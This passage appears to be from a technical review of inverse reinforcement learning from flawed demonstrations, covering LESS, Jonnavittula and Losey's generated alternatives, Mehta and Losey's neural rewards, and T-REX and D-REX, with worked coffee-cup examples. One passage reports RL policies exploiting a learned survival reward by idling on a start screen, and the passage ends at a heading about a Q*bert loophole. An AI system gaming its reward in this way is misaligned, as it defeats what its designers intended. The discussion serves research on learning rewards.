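The learning rule treats each member of Ξ_R as a separate option, so the number of alternatives matters as well as their quality. For example, with β = 5, a single demonstration that keeps 0.25 and one alternative that keeps 0.1 give a 68% belief in "keep upright". If the program instead generates ten nearly identical versions of that alternative, the belief rises to 79%, although the extra copies add no information about the user. With enough copies, it would reach about 82%.

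Near-copies of the demonstration have the opposite effect. Ten of them, together with the one alternative that keeps 0.1, lower the belief to 53%. Very gentle noise produces such copies, so a robot's confidence could depend on how many alternatives someone chose to generate and how strong they made the noise.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to the Boltzmann-rational model, which comes from theories about choices between distinct options. If someone can go left or right around an obstacle and both routes are equally good, the model gives each a probability of 50%. If two more routes are added that are almost the same as the right-hand one, the probability of going left drops to 25%. Trajectories vary continuously, so there are normally many similar options.

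Their alternative, LESS, divides each trajectory's term by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is. With β written out, it is

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β · r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′), where s(ξ, ξ′) = exp(−d² / 2w²)

Here d is the distance between the features of ξ and ξ′, and w is the bandwidth, which sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. (A constant factor in s cancels.) Ten exact copies of a trajectory, with nothing else nearby, would each count for a tenth, so together they would count as one.

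In the coffee example, a bandwidth of 0.05 lowers the belief from 79% to 69%, close to the 68% without the extra copies. But a bandwidth of 0.1 lowers it only to 77%, because the demonstration then counts as fairly similar to the alternatives too, so LESS shrinks its term along with theirs.

Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth that makes the sampled trajectories most likely. As printed, their formula includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, so the likelihood grows without limit as the bandwidth shrinks to zero. A working version presumably leaves that term out.

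#### Does the correction help?

Bobu and colleagues tested how people choose between routes with 80 online participants, excluding three who failed an attention check. Some saw one good route on the left of an obstacle and one on the right, and 47.5% of them chose the left. Others saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% did, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With only 37 people in the second group, the test could have missed a moderate error in LESS.

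This test examined how people choose between routes they can see. The case for the correction is simpler for generated alternatives. The coffee user never saw the ten copies, and their number comes from the program, so it carries no information about the user.

It is less clear that the correction leads to better rewards. In a simulated grid, Bobu and colleagues generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, LESS and Boltzmann. Inference was more accurate when it used the model that had produced the demonstrations. The correction therefore helps only if people resemble LESS, which the route experiment suggests they do.

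They also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a mug, keeping it near the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. For each person, they repeated the inference with ten random sets of alternatives and measured how much the resulting beliefs differed. On the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent beliefs than Boltzmann with sets of 10, 30 or 100 alternatives, but the two methods did not differ significantly with 300 or 1,000. When they pooled the demonstrations of all 12 people, Boltzmann was more consistent than LESS.

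LESS helped in the condition most like that of a robot with a few demonstrations from one user and a small generated set. But this experiment measured consistency, and nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so a consistent learner could still be wrong.

The same problem arises in training language models, where people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm fits a reward to their choices. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding an answer almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the reward learned by the standard method. They instead weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy then splits this share with the original and leaves the other answers' weights nearly unchanged.

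In one example, three answers are at corners of a square, and the one at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. After a near-copy is added at (0.9, 1), the two have weights of 0.025 and 0.395. The split is very uneven, but the pair's total weight rises only to 0.42.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust, assuming enough comparisons between every pair of answers. In a case study with descriptions of Paris, adding near-copies made the standard method rate art highest instead of romance, while the weighted method's rewards stayed roughly the same. Language models wrote the descriptions and played the people judging them. Procaccia and colleagues don't claim to show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

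For generated trajectories, the proof supports weighting by uniqueness in general more than it supports this exact scheme, because it covers a reward fitted to many pairwise comparisons, whereas Algorithm 1 puts all the alternatives into one sum. Neither form of weighting detects whether an alternative is worse than the demonstration, so a badly tuned penalty would still teach the learner the wrong preference.

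### Simulated users with known limits

Jonnavittula and Losey tested Algorithm 1 on simulated users whose limitations they chose themselves:

| Environment | What the user wants | What limits the user |
|---|---|---|
| Lavaworld | To steer a point to a goal and avoid lava | Sees only a limited area around the point |
| Cartpole | To keep a pole balanced | Can change the input only every so often |
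| Lander | To land a craft on the moon | Can change the input only every so often |
| Swarm | To get three race cars through an obstacle course | Controls one car at a time while all three move |

They compared their learner with three others. The first was given the user's real choice set, which a robot would not have in practice. The second used Bayesian IRL and assumed that the user could give any demonstration. The third, which they call Noise, generated only noisy deformations. They adapted it from Brown and colleagues' D-REX, but removed the ranking of noise levels that D-REX relies on.

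The researchers recorded each learner's confidence and its belief in the user's true reward. They conclude that their own learner inferred from suboptimal demonstrations what the users wanted.

These tests were probably relatively easy, for two reasons. First, Jonnavittula and Losey wrote a short list of candidate rewards for each environment, so the learner only had to pick the right one. Second, the users' limitations suit the generators. A user who can't change the input often could certainly have shown the trajectories with fewer changes that the consistent-input generator produces. Someone who controls one car at a time has to leave inputs out, much as the sparse-input generator does. Lavaworld is the exception, because limited vision has no obvious connection to sparse or steady inputs.

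### Ten students and a joystick

The user study is a harder test, since the people were real and the robot considered a continuous range of reward weights. Ten students at Virginia Tech, with an average age of 22, used the joystick and robot arm described earlier to demonstrate three tasks, three to five times each:

- In *Constraint*, they dropped trash into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm had to rotate to get around the obstacle, but the participants could only control the position of its hand.
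- In *Precision*, they stacked a marker while the experimenters added noise to the arm's motion.
- In *Coupling*, they carried the coffee with the controls that tip the cup.

The robot learned from each participant's recordings three times: with Bayesian IRL, with noisy alternatives only, and with the full Algorithm 1. To handle the continuous range, the full method used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which draws candidate weights in proportion to their probability. Jonnavittula and Losey measured regret and error, where error is the distance between the true weights and the average of the estimated weights.

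Bayesian IRL reproduced what the participants had demonstrated, including the parts they couldn't avoid. Using noisy alternatives alone was not enough to infer what the participants intended. The full method had lower error and regret than either approach, and its behaviour was close to optimal.

The robot then showed the participants what it had learned. For each method, they rated on a seven-point scale whether the robot had learned their goal, whether its behaviour was intuitive, whether it had gone beyond their demonstrations, whether they would trust it, and whether they would use the method again. The full method scored significantly higher than both baselines (p < 0.01).

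A strength of the design is that all three learners used the same recordings, so differences in the participants' skill can't explain the gap. Ten participants can also be enough to establish the direction of a large effect in this kind of study. If two methods were equally good, all ten people would get a better result from the same one only about twice in a thousand trials.

But the experiment can't establish how large the effect is for other people. The participants were young students, and the experimenters built their limits into the task. The paper is concerned with disabled or elderly users, whose own limits would vary much more from person to person. A tremor, for example, could make the steady alternatives better than the demonstration. The full method also has more settings to tune than the noise-only baseline, which may account for part of its lead.

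The gap between the full method and the noise-only baseline is probably the most informative result for anyone designing a generator. When the controls consistently tip the cup, as they do in the coffee task, small disturbances are about as likely to level it as to tip it further. An alternative that drops the correcting rotation avoids this problem if λ is small enough. This explanation fits the result, but the study didn't test it. The study also didn't test sparse and consistent inputs separately, so either could account for most of the improvement. Because the noise-only baseline lacked the ranking step, its poor performance is only weak evidence about D-REX itself.

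### Later studies

No independent group appears to have repeated the study as of October 2026. The dissertation *Teaching Robots using Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), also from Virginia Tech, again recommends underestimating the user, particularly in homes where people lack the expertise or patience to give perfect demonstrations.

The closest thing to a follow-up is work by Mehta and Losey, from the same university and with one author in common. Their robot learns a reward from scratch with a neural network and compares the user's input with smooth noisy deformations of it, but not with sparse or consistent alternatives. It also learns from corrections, where the user pushes the arm onto a better path, and from rankings of its own attempts.

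In the user study, 15 people taught a robot arm by guiding it with their hands, five for each of three tasks. With two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings, the robot had lower average regret than with three other methods that also used six interactions. The difference from behaviour cloning was significant on only one task.

Their simulations are more relevant here because they isolate the effect of the demonstrations. With six demonstrations and no other feedback, the learner that compared demonstrations with noisy versions of them had higher regret than behaviour cloning, which just copies the demonstrations.

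However, this isn't a fair test of learning from flawed demonstrations, because the simulated people knew their reward and gave demonstrations that optimised it. The robot had little to improve on, so copying was a strong strategy. Learning a reward with a neural network also takes more data than learning one from a short list of known features. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier study's finding that noise alone is a weak source of alternatives when the robot has only a few demonstrations.

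Two papers from 2025 use generated alternatives in other ways. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* treats actions close to the demonstrated one as what the user may have meant to do, rather than as worse options the user rejected.

*CREStE* (2025), a method for navigation without a map, generates ten alternatives for each expert path by shifting three control points, bending half to each side. People select which alternatives to use as counterexamples, so the method doesn't require all of them to be worse than the expert's path. One to five of these labels per example significantly improved the learned reward. Such labels would handle cases where a generator accidentally improves on the user, because someone would notice that the cup in the alternative was straighter. But the user, or somebody else, has to provide feedback beyond the demonstrations.

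## Fitting a reward to the comparison

When the robot has only a few candidate rewards, such as "keep upright" and "spill", it can compute its belief in each one directly. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of features, each weight can take any value, so there are infinitely many candidates. The robot then has to search for weights that make the demonstration more probable than the alternatives.

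### One update by hand

For one demonstration ξ, the Boltzmann-rational model with the reward θ · Φ has the log-likelihood

log P(ξ) = β · θ · Φ(ξ) − log Σ exp(β · θ · Φ(ξ′))

where the sum runs over the robot's estimated choice set Ξ_R. The gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises this fastest, is

β · [Φ(ξ) − Σ P(ξ′) · Φ(ξ′)]

The gradient for the reward weights is the demonstration's features minus the average features of the comparison set, with each trajectory weighted by its current probability. For example, if the demonstration tilts a cup less than this average, the update lowers the weight on tilt.

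Take the one-step carry from the discussion of sparse inputs. The user moved the cup by 1.0 and tilted it by 0.4, and the sparse alternative moved it by 0.8 and tilted it by 0.48. Add a noisy alternative that moves the cup by 1.0 and tilts it by 0.6. Let β = 5 and start with both weights at zero, so that all three carries are equally probable. The average tilt is then 0.493 and the average distance 0.933. The gradient is 5 × (0.4 − 0.493) = −0.47 for tilt and 5 × (1 − 0.933) = 0.33 for distance. Adding this to the weights changes the probabilities as follows:

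| Carry | Tilt | Distance | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.40 | 1.0 | 33% | 45% |
| Sparse alternative | 0.48 | 0.8 | 33% | 27% |
| Noisy alternative | 0.60 | 1.0 | 33% | 28% |

The demonstration now counts for more in the average, so the next gradient is a little smaller, at −0.39 and 0.27.

### Where the updates stop

The gradient is zero only when the average features equal the demonstration's. That never happens in this example, because both alternatives tilt the cup more than the user did and keep the average tilt above 0.4 as long as they have any probability. The updates therefore keep lowering the weight on tilt.

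With the full range of five carries, the updates stop when the average fraction of coffee kept matches the user's 0.25. If that fraction is the only feature, this happens when β times the weight is about −2.3, which rewards spilling. Standard IRL therefore copies the user's mistake, because it looks for the reward under which the average carry spills as much as the user's did. Leaving out the carries that the user couldn't have shown removes this stopping point, and the weights then favor keeping more coffee than the user did.

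Because the weights would otherwise grow without limit, the robot has to constrain their size, for instance by penalising large weights or by fixing the length of θ at one. Fixing the length keeps all the information about what the user wants, but someone then has to choose β by hand.

### Sampling the weights

Even with the length fixed, many weights fit. In the example, nearly a third of all possible directions for θ rank the demonstration first, including some that penalise distance slightly. A single best answer would hide this uncertainty, so in their user study Jonnavittula and Losey drew many candidate weights using Metropolis–Hastings sampling. In its simplest form, this works as follows:

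1. Start with some weights θ.
2. Change them slightly at random to get a proposal θ′.
3. Divide the belief in θ′ by the belief in θ. If the result is 1 or more, move to θ′. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the result.
4. Record the current weights and go back to step 2.

After many rounds, the share of records in any region approaches the probability that the belief assigns to that region. Step 3 needs only a ratio, so the belief's normalising constant cancels, which avoids an integral over all possible weights. The sum over Ξ_R doesn't cancel, but it contains only a few trajectories.

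For example, suppose the current weights are 0 on tilt and 1 on distance, and the proposed weights are −0.6 on tilt and 0.8 on distance. With β = 5 and a flat prior, the demonstration has a probability of 42% under the current weights and 53% under the proposed weights, so the sampler accepts the proposal. If the sampler later proposes moving back, it accepts that move 80% of the time.

Jonnavittula and Losey then average the sampled weights and have the robot plan with the average. This is sensible for a linear reward, because the trajectory with the highest reward under the average weights also has the highest average reward across the samples. They don't specify the size of the random changes or the prior. With a flat prior over unlimited weights, the sampler would drift towards ever larger weights, so they presumably limited the weights.

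### Samples in place of all trajectories

Other researchers had used generated trajectories in IRL well before this, often for a different purpose. Standard IRL needs a sum over every trajectory the robot could follow, and a robot arm has too many to list. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that sum from a sample.

Their method looks for a distribution over trajectories that stays as close as possible to that of a baseline policy while its average features match the demonstrations' within a small tolerance. The solution is the baseline's distribution multiplied by exp(θ · Φ), and the gradient is again the demonstrations' features minus a weighted average, apart from a small term for the tolerance. To estimate the average, the robot runs any policy it likes and gives each resulting trajectory an importance weight:

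(probability of its actions under the baseline) / (probability of its actions under the policy the robot ran)

If the robot was twice as likely as the baseline to choose a trajectory's actions, that trajectory gets a weight of one half. The environment's randomness affects both probabilities equally and cancels out, so the robot doesn't need a model of how the environment responds to its actions.

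The method needed few demonstrations. With ten expert demonstrations, it learned to drive nearly optimally on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states. On a 50-by-50 grid, ten sampled trajectories were enough to recover a reward similar to the expert's. Boularias and colleagues also recorded people playing ball-in-a-cup, where the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. They used ten successful catches as demonstrations and 290 features. Once the method had 1,000 sampled trajectories, the resulting policy caught the ball every time.

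Boularias and colleagues point out that the expert need not be optimal. But like Abbeel and Ng, they guarantee only a return close to the expert's, which doesn't help the coffee user.

#### What the importance weights change

Suppose a program draws 100 carries from the full range: 40 that keep nothing, 40 that keep 0.25, 10 that keep 0.5, 5 that keep 0.75, and 5 that keep 1. Importance weights correct for the uneven draw, so the five kinds of carry count equally, and with β = 5 the belief in "keep upright" is the same 8% as before. Without the weights, the belief is 34%, because the sample contains few of the level carries that count against "keep upright". Drawing more samples in the same proportions wouldn't change the 34%.

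*Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) presents a method that requires each demonstration to be only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. The paper uses the method to learn how a robot arm should choose among joint positions that put its hand in the same place, and how it should move when grasping objects. According to *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), the method samples trajectories near the demonstrations, and Kalakrishnan and colleagues suggested dropping the importance weights. Finn and colleagues object that without the weights, the likelihood estimate is inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't approach the right value as the sample grows, and the method fails to recover good rewards.

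In Jonnavittula and Losey's learning rule, the comparison set contains only the demonstrations and the generated alternatives, with no importance weights, because it is meant to represent what this user could have done. The objection would be correct if the set were meant to represent every trajectory the robot could follow, but reweighting it to do so would bring back the assumption that the user could have carried the cup level.

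Jonnavittula and Losey describe both earlier methods as comparing demonstrations with noisy perturbations of those demonstrations. The description fits the method of Kalakrishnan and colleagues better than that of Boularias and colleagues, who sampled their racetrack trajectories from a policy that picks actions uniformly at random.

But sampling nearby alternatives is not enough to make the robot improve on the user. Levine and Koltun's *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* also requires only local optimality, because it approximates the reward around each demonstration. The coffee user's carry isn't even locally optimal, since the user would prefer a slightly straighter carry but can't produce it with the joystick. A method that treats the carry as a local optimum would conclude that the user wanted that much tilt.

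### Generating alternatives from the current reward

A more recent method replaces local sampling. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, argue that trajectories sampled around a demonstration may be too uninformative and too similar to represent the task as a whole. Their method uses the best trajectory under the current weights as an alternative. It then updates the weights, computes a new best trajectory, and accepts the update only if the new trajectory is closer to the demonstration in features or total cost.

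The method was tested on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. On maps with one, four and five obstacles, it converged after six, two and two rounds, respectively, using only the most recent alternative in each round. Two methods that sample locally started with 20 noisy trajectories each. One failed to learn to avoid obstacles. On the map with four obstacles, the other learned a reward that left the point stuck whenever it started behind them.

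This is decent evidence that local samples can miss important parts of a task, although three small maps don't show how often. Mehrdad and colleagues generated the demonstrations by optimising a known cost built from the same kinds of features, so imitating them was the right goal. With the coffee user, the method could generate a carry with less tilt than the demonstration, but it would treat that carry as worse and adjust the weights to make it less probable. The rule for accepting updates would also tend to reject weights that keep the cup straighter than the user did.

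Finn and colleagues use a similar loop with a neural network as the reward. The robot practises under the current reward, adds its attempts to the sample and refits the reward. A flexible reward can give a very high score to an absurd motion that no sample covers, but once the robot tries that motion, the next update lowers its score. The update also lowers the score of a real improvement on the user's carry, because that also scores higher than the demonstration.

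### Learning without chosen features

The weighted sums above require someone to decide in advance which features could matter. If nobody thought to include tilt, no choice of weights would keep the cup upright. Mehta and Losey therefore use neural networks that give every state a score, and add up the scores along a trajectory to get its total, R(ξ).

They generate the alternatives with the smooth deformations described earlier. Each alternative then forms a pair with its demonstration. The probability that the demonstration is better follows the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and β = 1, and the loss is the average of

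−log [exp R(ξ) / (exp R(ξ) + exp R(ξ′))]

over the deformations, summed over the demonstrations. If the demonstration scores 1 point more than the alternative, the model gives it a 73% chance of being better and the loss is 0.31. With a gap of 3 points, the chance is 95% and the loss 0.05. For a linear reward, minimising the loss on one pair would follow the same gradient as above with a set of two trajectories.

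The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the network's scores also need a limit. Mehta and Losey restrict each state's score to between −1 and 1. They train three networks and average the scores.

Corrections and rankings fit into the same loss. A corrected segment should score higher than both the robot's original segment and deformations of the correction. Each ranked attempt should score higher than those below it. The robot can also choose which attempts to show the user, favouring pairs on which the three networks disagree.

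The robot turns the scores into a motion by searching directly for the trajectory with the highest total score, given its start and, if known, its goal. Mehta and Losey use sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly solves a simpler approximation of the problem. This avoids the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which could be slow or dangerous with a person next to the arm. In their user study, teaching and training took about 10 minutes, compared with more than 15 on average for the two methods that used reinforcement learning.

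### What demonstrations achieve alone

In the first simulation, fifteen simulated people taught a robot arm to carry coffee, either close to a table or without passing over a laptop. Each version of the method used a different combination of feedback, with six interactions divided equally among the kinds it included. The method did worse than behaviour cloning with demonstrations alone, and about as well as cloning with corrections alone. With two interactions of each of the three kinds, it beat every version that used only one or two kinds, and also beat cloning (p < 0.05).

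Corrections alone, or demonstrations with corrections, gave lower regret than demonstrations alone or demonstrations with rankings. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing, since the person gives all the demonstrations before the robot learns anything but gives each correction in response to what the robot does. Corrections also supply comparisons at places the robot reaches by following its learned reward, and those places may be far from any demonstration.

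Another experiment simulated 500 people with randomly chosen rewards, who each gave one demonstration and then ten rankings. Adding the rankings significantly reduced regret, and the method learned faster when the robot chose what to ask about. This shows that rankings add information, but not that they are better than demonstrations for the same effort, because the demonstration-only version received no further input.

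In the study with 15 real people, the full method always received all three kinds of feedback, so its lower regret could come from the comparison with deformations, from the extra kinds of feedback, or from both. People rated the full method as better at learning the task than all three baselines, but their ratings of whether they would use it again didn't differ significantly from those for cloning (p = 0.353).

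### A flexible reward with only local comparisons

The strongest case for using a neural reward is when the list of features is incomplete. Mehta and Losey ran a simulation with one demonstration and 19 corrections, in which the robot was given the distance to the goal but not the other relevant feature. On the upright-cup task, their method had lower regret than both feature-based baselines. One of these, Coactive, had no feature to adjust except distance, so it used every correction as information about distance.

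When the robot knew all the features, the neural reward lost this advantage. Both baselines did better than it on the upright-cup task, even though the networks received the same features as extra inputs.

A weighted sum also extends a trend beyond the data, which a network may not do. Suppose the user tilts the cup by 0.4 and the alternatives tilt it by 0.5 and 0.6. With a weighted sum, preferring 0.4 to both implies that an upright cup is better still. A network could learn the same trend, but it could also learn a score that peaks at 0.4 and falls in both directions. Both scores fit the comparisons equally well, because none of the comparisons involves a straighter cup. The robot's behavior then depends on how the network scores motions unlike those in its data, and those scores may also reflect something irrelevant.

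Deformations in both directions make this worse. In the earlier example, alternatives with tilts of 0.3 and 0.5 cancel out under a weighted sum, so the robot learns nothing about tilt. But a network can fit both comparisons with a score such as −300 × (tilt − 0.4)², which puts the demonstration 3 points ahead of each alternative. The robot then becomes confident that the user wants a tilt of exactly 0.4, and optimising this score reproduces the spill.

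This problem can't show up in Mehta and Losey's simulations, because their simulated people optimised the true reward, so a peak at the demonstration was roughly in the right place. They acknowledge that their method doesn't handle a persistent bias, such as when a person can't reach the far side of a table and every demonstration stops short of the goal. They suggest combining demonstrations with feedback that doesn't share the bias, since this person could still watch two motions that reach the far side and say which is better. Similarly, the coffee user could say that a tilt of 0.3 is better than 0.4, whereas the automatic comparison treats 0.4 as better.

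## Ranking trajectories by how much noise was added

When a robot compares a demonstration only with deformations of it, a neural reward can peak at the demonstration and reproduce the user's mistake. Comparing the worse trajectories with each other gives the network more evidence of a trend. Suppose the demonstration has a tilt of 0.4, and the rankings place 0.5 above 0.6 and 0.6 above 0.8. A reward that falls steadily as tilt increases fits all the data. A reward that peaks at 0.4 also fits, but it too must keep falling up to 0.8.

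### T-REX needs a ranking

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which learns a reward from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. As in Mehta and Losey's later method, a neural network scores each state, and the scores along a trajectory add up to its predicted return. Both methods also use the same loss for a pair of trajectories, the negative logarithm of the probability that the Boltzmann-rational model, with two options and β = 1, gives to the better one. Mehta and Losey pair each demonstration with a deformation of it, but T-REX can use any two trajectories where one ranks below the other, even if both are bad.

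For example, two carries of the coffee cup might have four recorded states each. Before training, the network scores the states of the better carry 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, a total of 0.5, and those of the worse carry 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, a total of 0.8. It therefore gives the better carry only a 43% chance of being better, and the loss is 0.85. A gradient step raises every score in the better carry and lowers every score in the worse one, in proportion to the remaining 57%. With a step size of 0.1, each score would move by 0.057 if the network could adjust it separately. The totals would then be 0.73 and 0.57, the chance would rise to 54% and the loss would fall to 0.62.

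A single pair can't show which moment made one carry better. The network has to learn that from many pairs. Across those pairs, training raises the predicted reward of states common to good and bad carries about as often as it lowers it.

T-REX gets enough pairs from a few demonstrations by cutting trajectories into snippets and giving each snippet the rank of the trajectory it came from. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues made 6,000 pairs from 12 demonstrations. Some of these pairs are ranked wrongly, because a good game can have a bad stretch. Brown and colleagues also required the snippet from the better game to start no earlier than the one from the worse game, which favours rewards that increase as the game goes on.

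With rankings based on the true scores, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. With rankings from online workers, who ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, it outperformed the demonstrator in five. In a test with a simulated robot, the method tolerated up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order.

The ranking can be rough, but the method still needs a source for it. Brown and colleagues also tried ranking a learning agent's attempts in the order it produced them, assuming that later attempts are better. On the simulated robots, this mostly worked about as well as the true ranking. But it requires recordings of someone improving, and the coffee user makes the same mistake every time.

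### How D-REX makes its own ranking

D-REX, short for Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, creates worse attempts by making a copy of the demonstrator act increasingly at random. Brown and colleagues give the following steps:

1. Fit a policy to the demonstrated states and actions by behaviour cloning.
2. Choose several noise levels ε between 0 and 1, and run the clone several times at each. At every time step, it takes its usual action with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random action otherwise.
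3. For any two runs at different noise levels, label the one with less noise as better.
4. Fit a reward to these labels with T-REX.
5. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning to maximise that reward.

The Atari experiments used five noise levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), with 20 runs at each. One passage in the appendix gives the lowest level as 0.01. The resulting 100 ranked trajectories supplied 40,000 pairs of snippets. The simulated robot experiments used 20 evenly spaced levels from 0 to 0.95, with five runs at each.

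The Atari noise levels start slightly above zero because a clone with no randomness often gets stuck. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to launch a new ball after losing one, and a clone may never press it.

For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues also added four recordings per game in which the player does nothing, and ranked them below everything else. Without these recordings, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and the new policy sometimes stayed at the start screen, accumulating this reward. They acknowledge that the recordings build some knowledge of the task into the reward function. The addition is small, but it qualifies their claim to need no information beyond the demonstrations.

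### What graded noise reveals about the reward

The learner gives a positive weight to features that become rarer as noise increases, because the demonstrator was probably producing them on purpose, and a negative weight to features that become more common. A feature that stays the same at every noise level provides no information, so its weight stays near zero.

The coffee carry illustrates this. Suppose the clone tilts the cup by 0.4, as the user did, and random actions add a normally distributed error to the tilt, with a standard deviation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 depending on the noise level. More noise also makes the cup stop further from its destination. The average features are then:

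| Noise | Size of the tilt | Distance covered | Height of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Low | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 0.47 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| High | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If a weighted sum of features starts with all weights at zero, the first update is proportional to the average difference in features between the better and worse member of each pair. Over the six pairs of noise levels, that difference is −0.17 for tilt, 0.45 for distance and zero for the height of the table. The weights therefore move towards carrying the cup further and tilting it less.

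Low noise has the same weakness as small deformations because it barely changes the average tilt. More than four fifths of the evidence against tilt comes from the three pairs that include the highest noise level, where errors can tip the cup well past upright in either direction. A wide range of noise levels can therefore help with a persistent mistake when low noise alone can't. The labels record only which run had more noise, not how much more.

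But the reasoning applies to anything the clone does consistently, including its mistakes. If the user always swings the cup in a wide arc, random actions will break up the arc, and the learner may conclude that the arc was intentional.

Brown and colleagues also argue that rankings narrow down the reward faster than a demonstration alone. Suppose a user puts the cup on the table when it could also have gone on the floor or on a laptop. The demonstration shows only that the table is best, while a ranking of all three outcomes also shows that the laptop is worse than the floor. If each comparison were a random true constraint on the reward weights, it would eliminate about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons would eliminate about 99%. But adding noise doesn't produce random constraints. Most of the resulting comparisons are between a competent run and a clumsier one,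 so later comparisons probably add much less information than the first few.

### Does performance fall as noise rises?

The labels are only right if noisier runs are worse. Brown and colleagues assume that the demonstrations are better than random play, and that a noisier clone gets steadily worse until it plays at random. In an appendix, they support this by counting mistakes. They assume that each state has exactly one best action, that the states visited are independent of each other, and that the clone picks the best action with the same probability q everywhere. If there are n possible actions, the expected number of mistakes in T steps is

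T · [(1 − q)(1 − ε) + ε · (n − 1)/n]

The first term counts the clone's mistakes, and the second counts mistakes from random actions. When n is large, the formula is close to T · [1 − q(1 − ε)]. For a clone that picks the best action 60% of the time over 1,000 steps, the expected number of mistakes rises from 400 without noise to 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. Over many steps, the actual number is very likely to be close to the expected number.

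The formula implies that mistakes increase with noise only if the clone is better than random, meaning that q is greater than 1/n. In a game with four actions, the 60% clone goes from 400 mistakes to 750 as noise goes from zero to one. A clone that picks the best action only 20% of the time goes from 800 to 750, so noise improves its play and every label would favor the worse trajectory.

Even when the averages are in the right order, individual snippets may not be. For the 60% clone, with many possible actions and snippets of 50 steps, a snippet at noise level 0.30 contains fewer mistakes than one at 0.25 about a third of the time. A snippet at 0.55 contains fewer mistakes than one at 0.25 only about 2% of the time. This is probably why Brown and colleagues discarded pairs with noise levels less than 0.3 apart for the simulated robots. They found that doing so made learning more stable.

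The paper's main text says the appendix proves that, with high probability, returns fall as noise rises. But the appendix proves only that the number of mistakes rises, and some mistakes reduce the return more than others. It connects mistakes to returns with a theorem that gives an upper bound on the return lost to a clone's errors. This bound rises with noise, but that doesn't show that the actual loss rises too. The assumption of a constant q is also doubtful for the coffee user, whose clone may move the cup well at most moments but miss the levelling rotation nearly every time.

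The measurements are better evidence than the proof. Brown and colleagues ran the clones at increasing noise levels on all nine tasks, and the clones' true returns fell almost steadily to the level of random play.

### Results on robots and games

The 2019 experiments used seven Atari games and two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah, which both had to move forward. D-REX received one demonstration of 1,000 steps for each robot and ten demonstrations for each game. The PPO algorithm then optimised the learned reward for 1 million steps on the robots and 50 million frames on the games. Brown and colleagues masked the score on the game screen so that the reward network couldn't use it.

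They compared D-REX with GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy until a second network can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. On the games, they also trained an agent that got a reward of 1 for every time step it survived. The average true returns were:

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | GAIL | Survival bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 2,700 | not tested |
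| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | 85 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX did better than the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. In five of the games, even its worst run beat the best demonstration. It also didn't need a good clone. On HalfCheetah, the clone scored −116, far below the demonstration, but a policy trained on the reward learned from the clone's noisy runs still scored 973.

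GAIL did better than D-REX on Hopper, as Brown and colleagues point out, and scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. Since GAIL is only trained to match the demonstrator, beating the demonstration on Hopper isn't strong evidence that a method has recovered the demonstrator's goal. D-REX's Hopper runs also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1,574.

Brown and colleagues report an average improvement of 39% over the best demonstration across the games, excluding Q\*bert. That average isn't very informative because it combines a 226% gain on Beam Rider with a 168% loss on Pong, where scores can be negative and percentages mean little. Gains on the other four games range from 11% on Seaquest to 85% on Enduro.

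The choice of tasks may also make D-REX look better than it is. The earlier T-REX experiments included two more tasks, the Atari game Hero and a four-legged robot called Ant. T-REX scored 0 on Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235, and on Ant it did worse than the demonstrator in one of two settings. The D-REX paper has no results for either task. Its appendix describes how to mask the screen in Hero, but this could be left over from the earlier paper.

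#### The Q\*bert loophole

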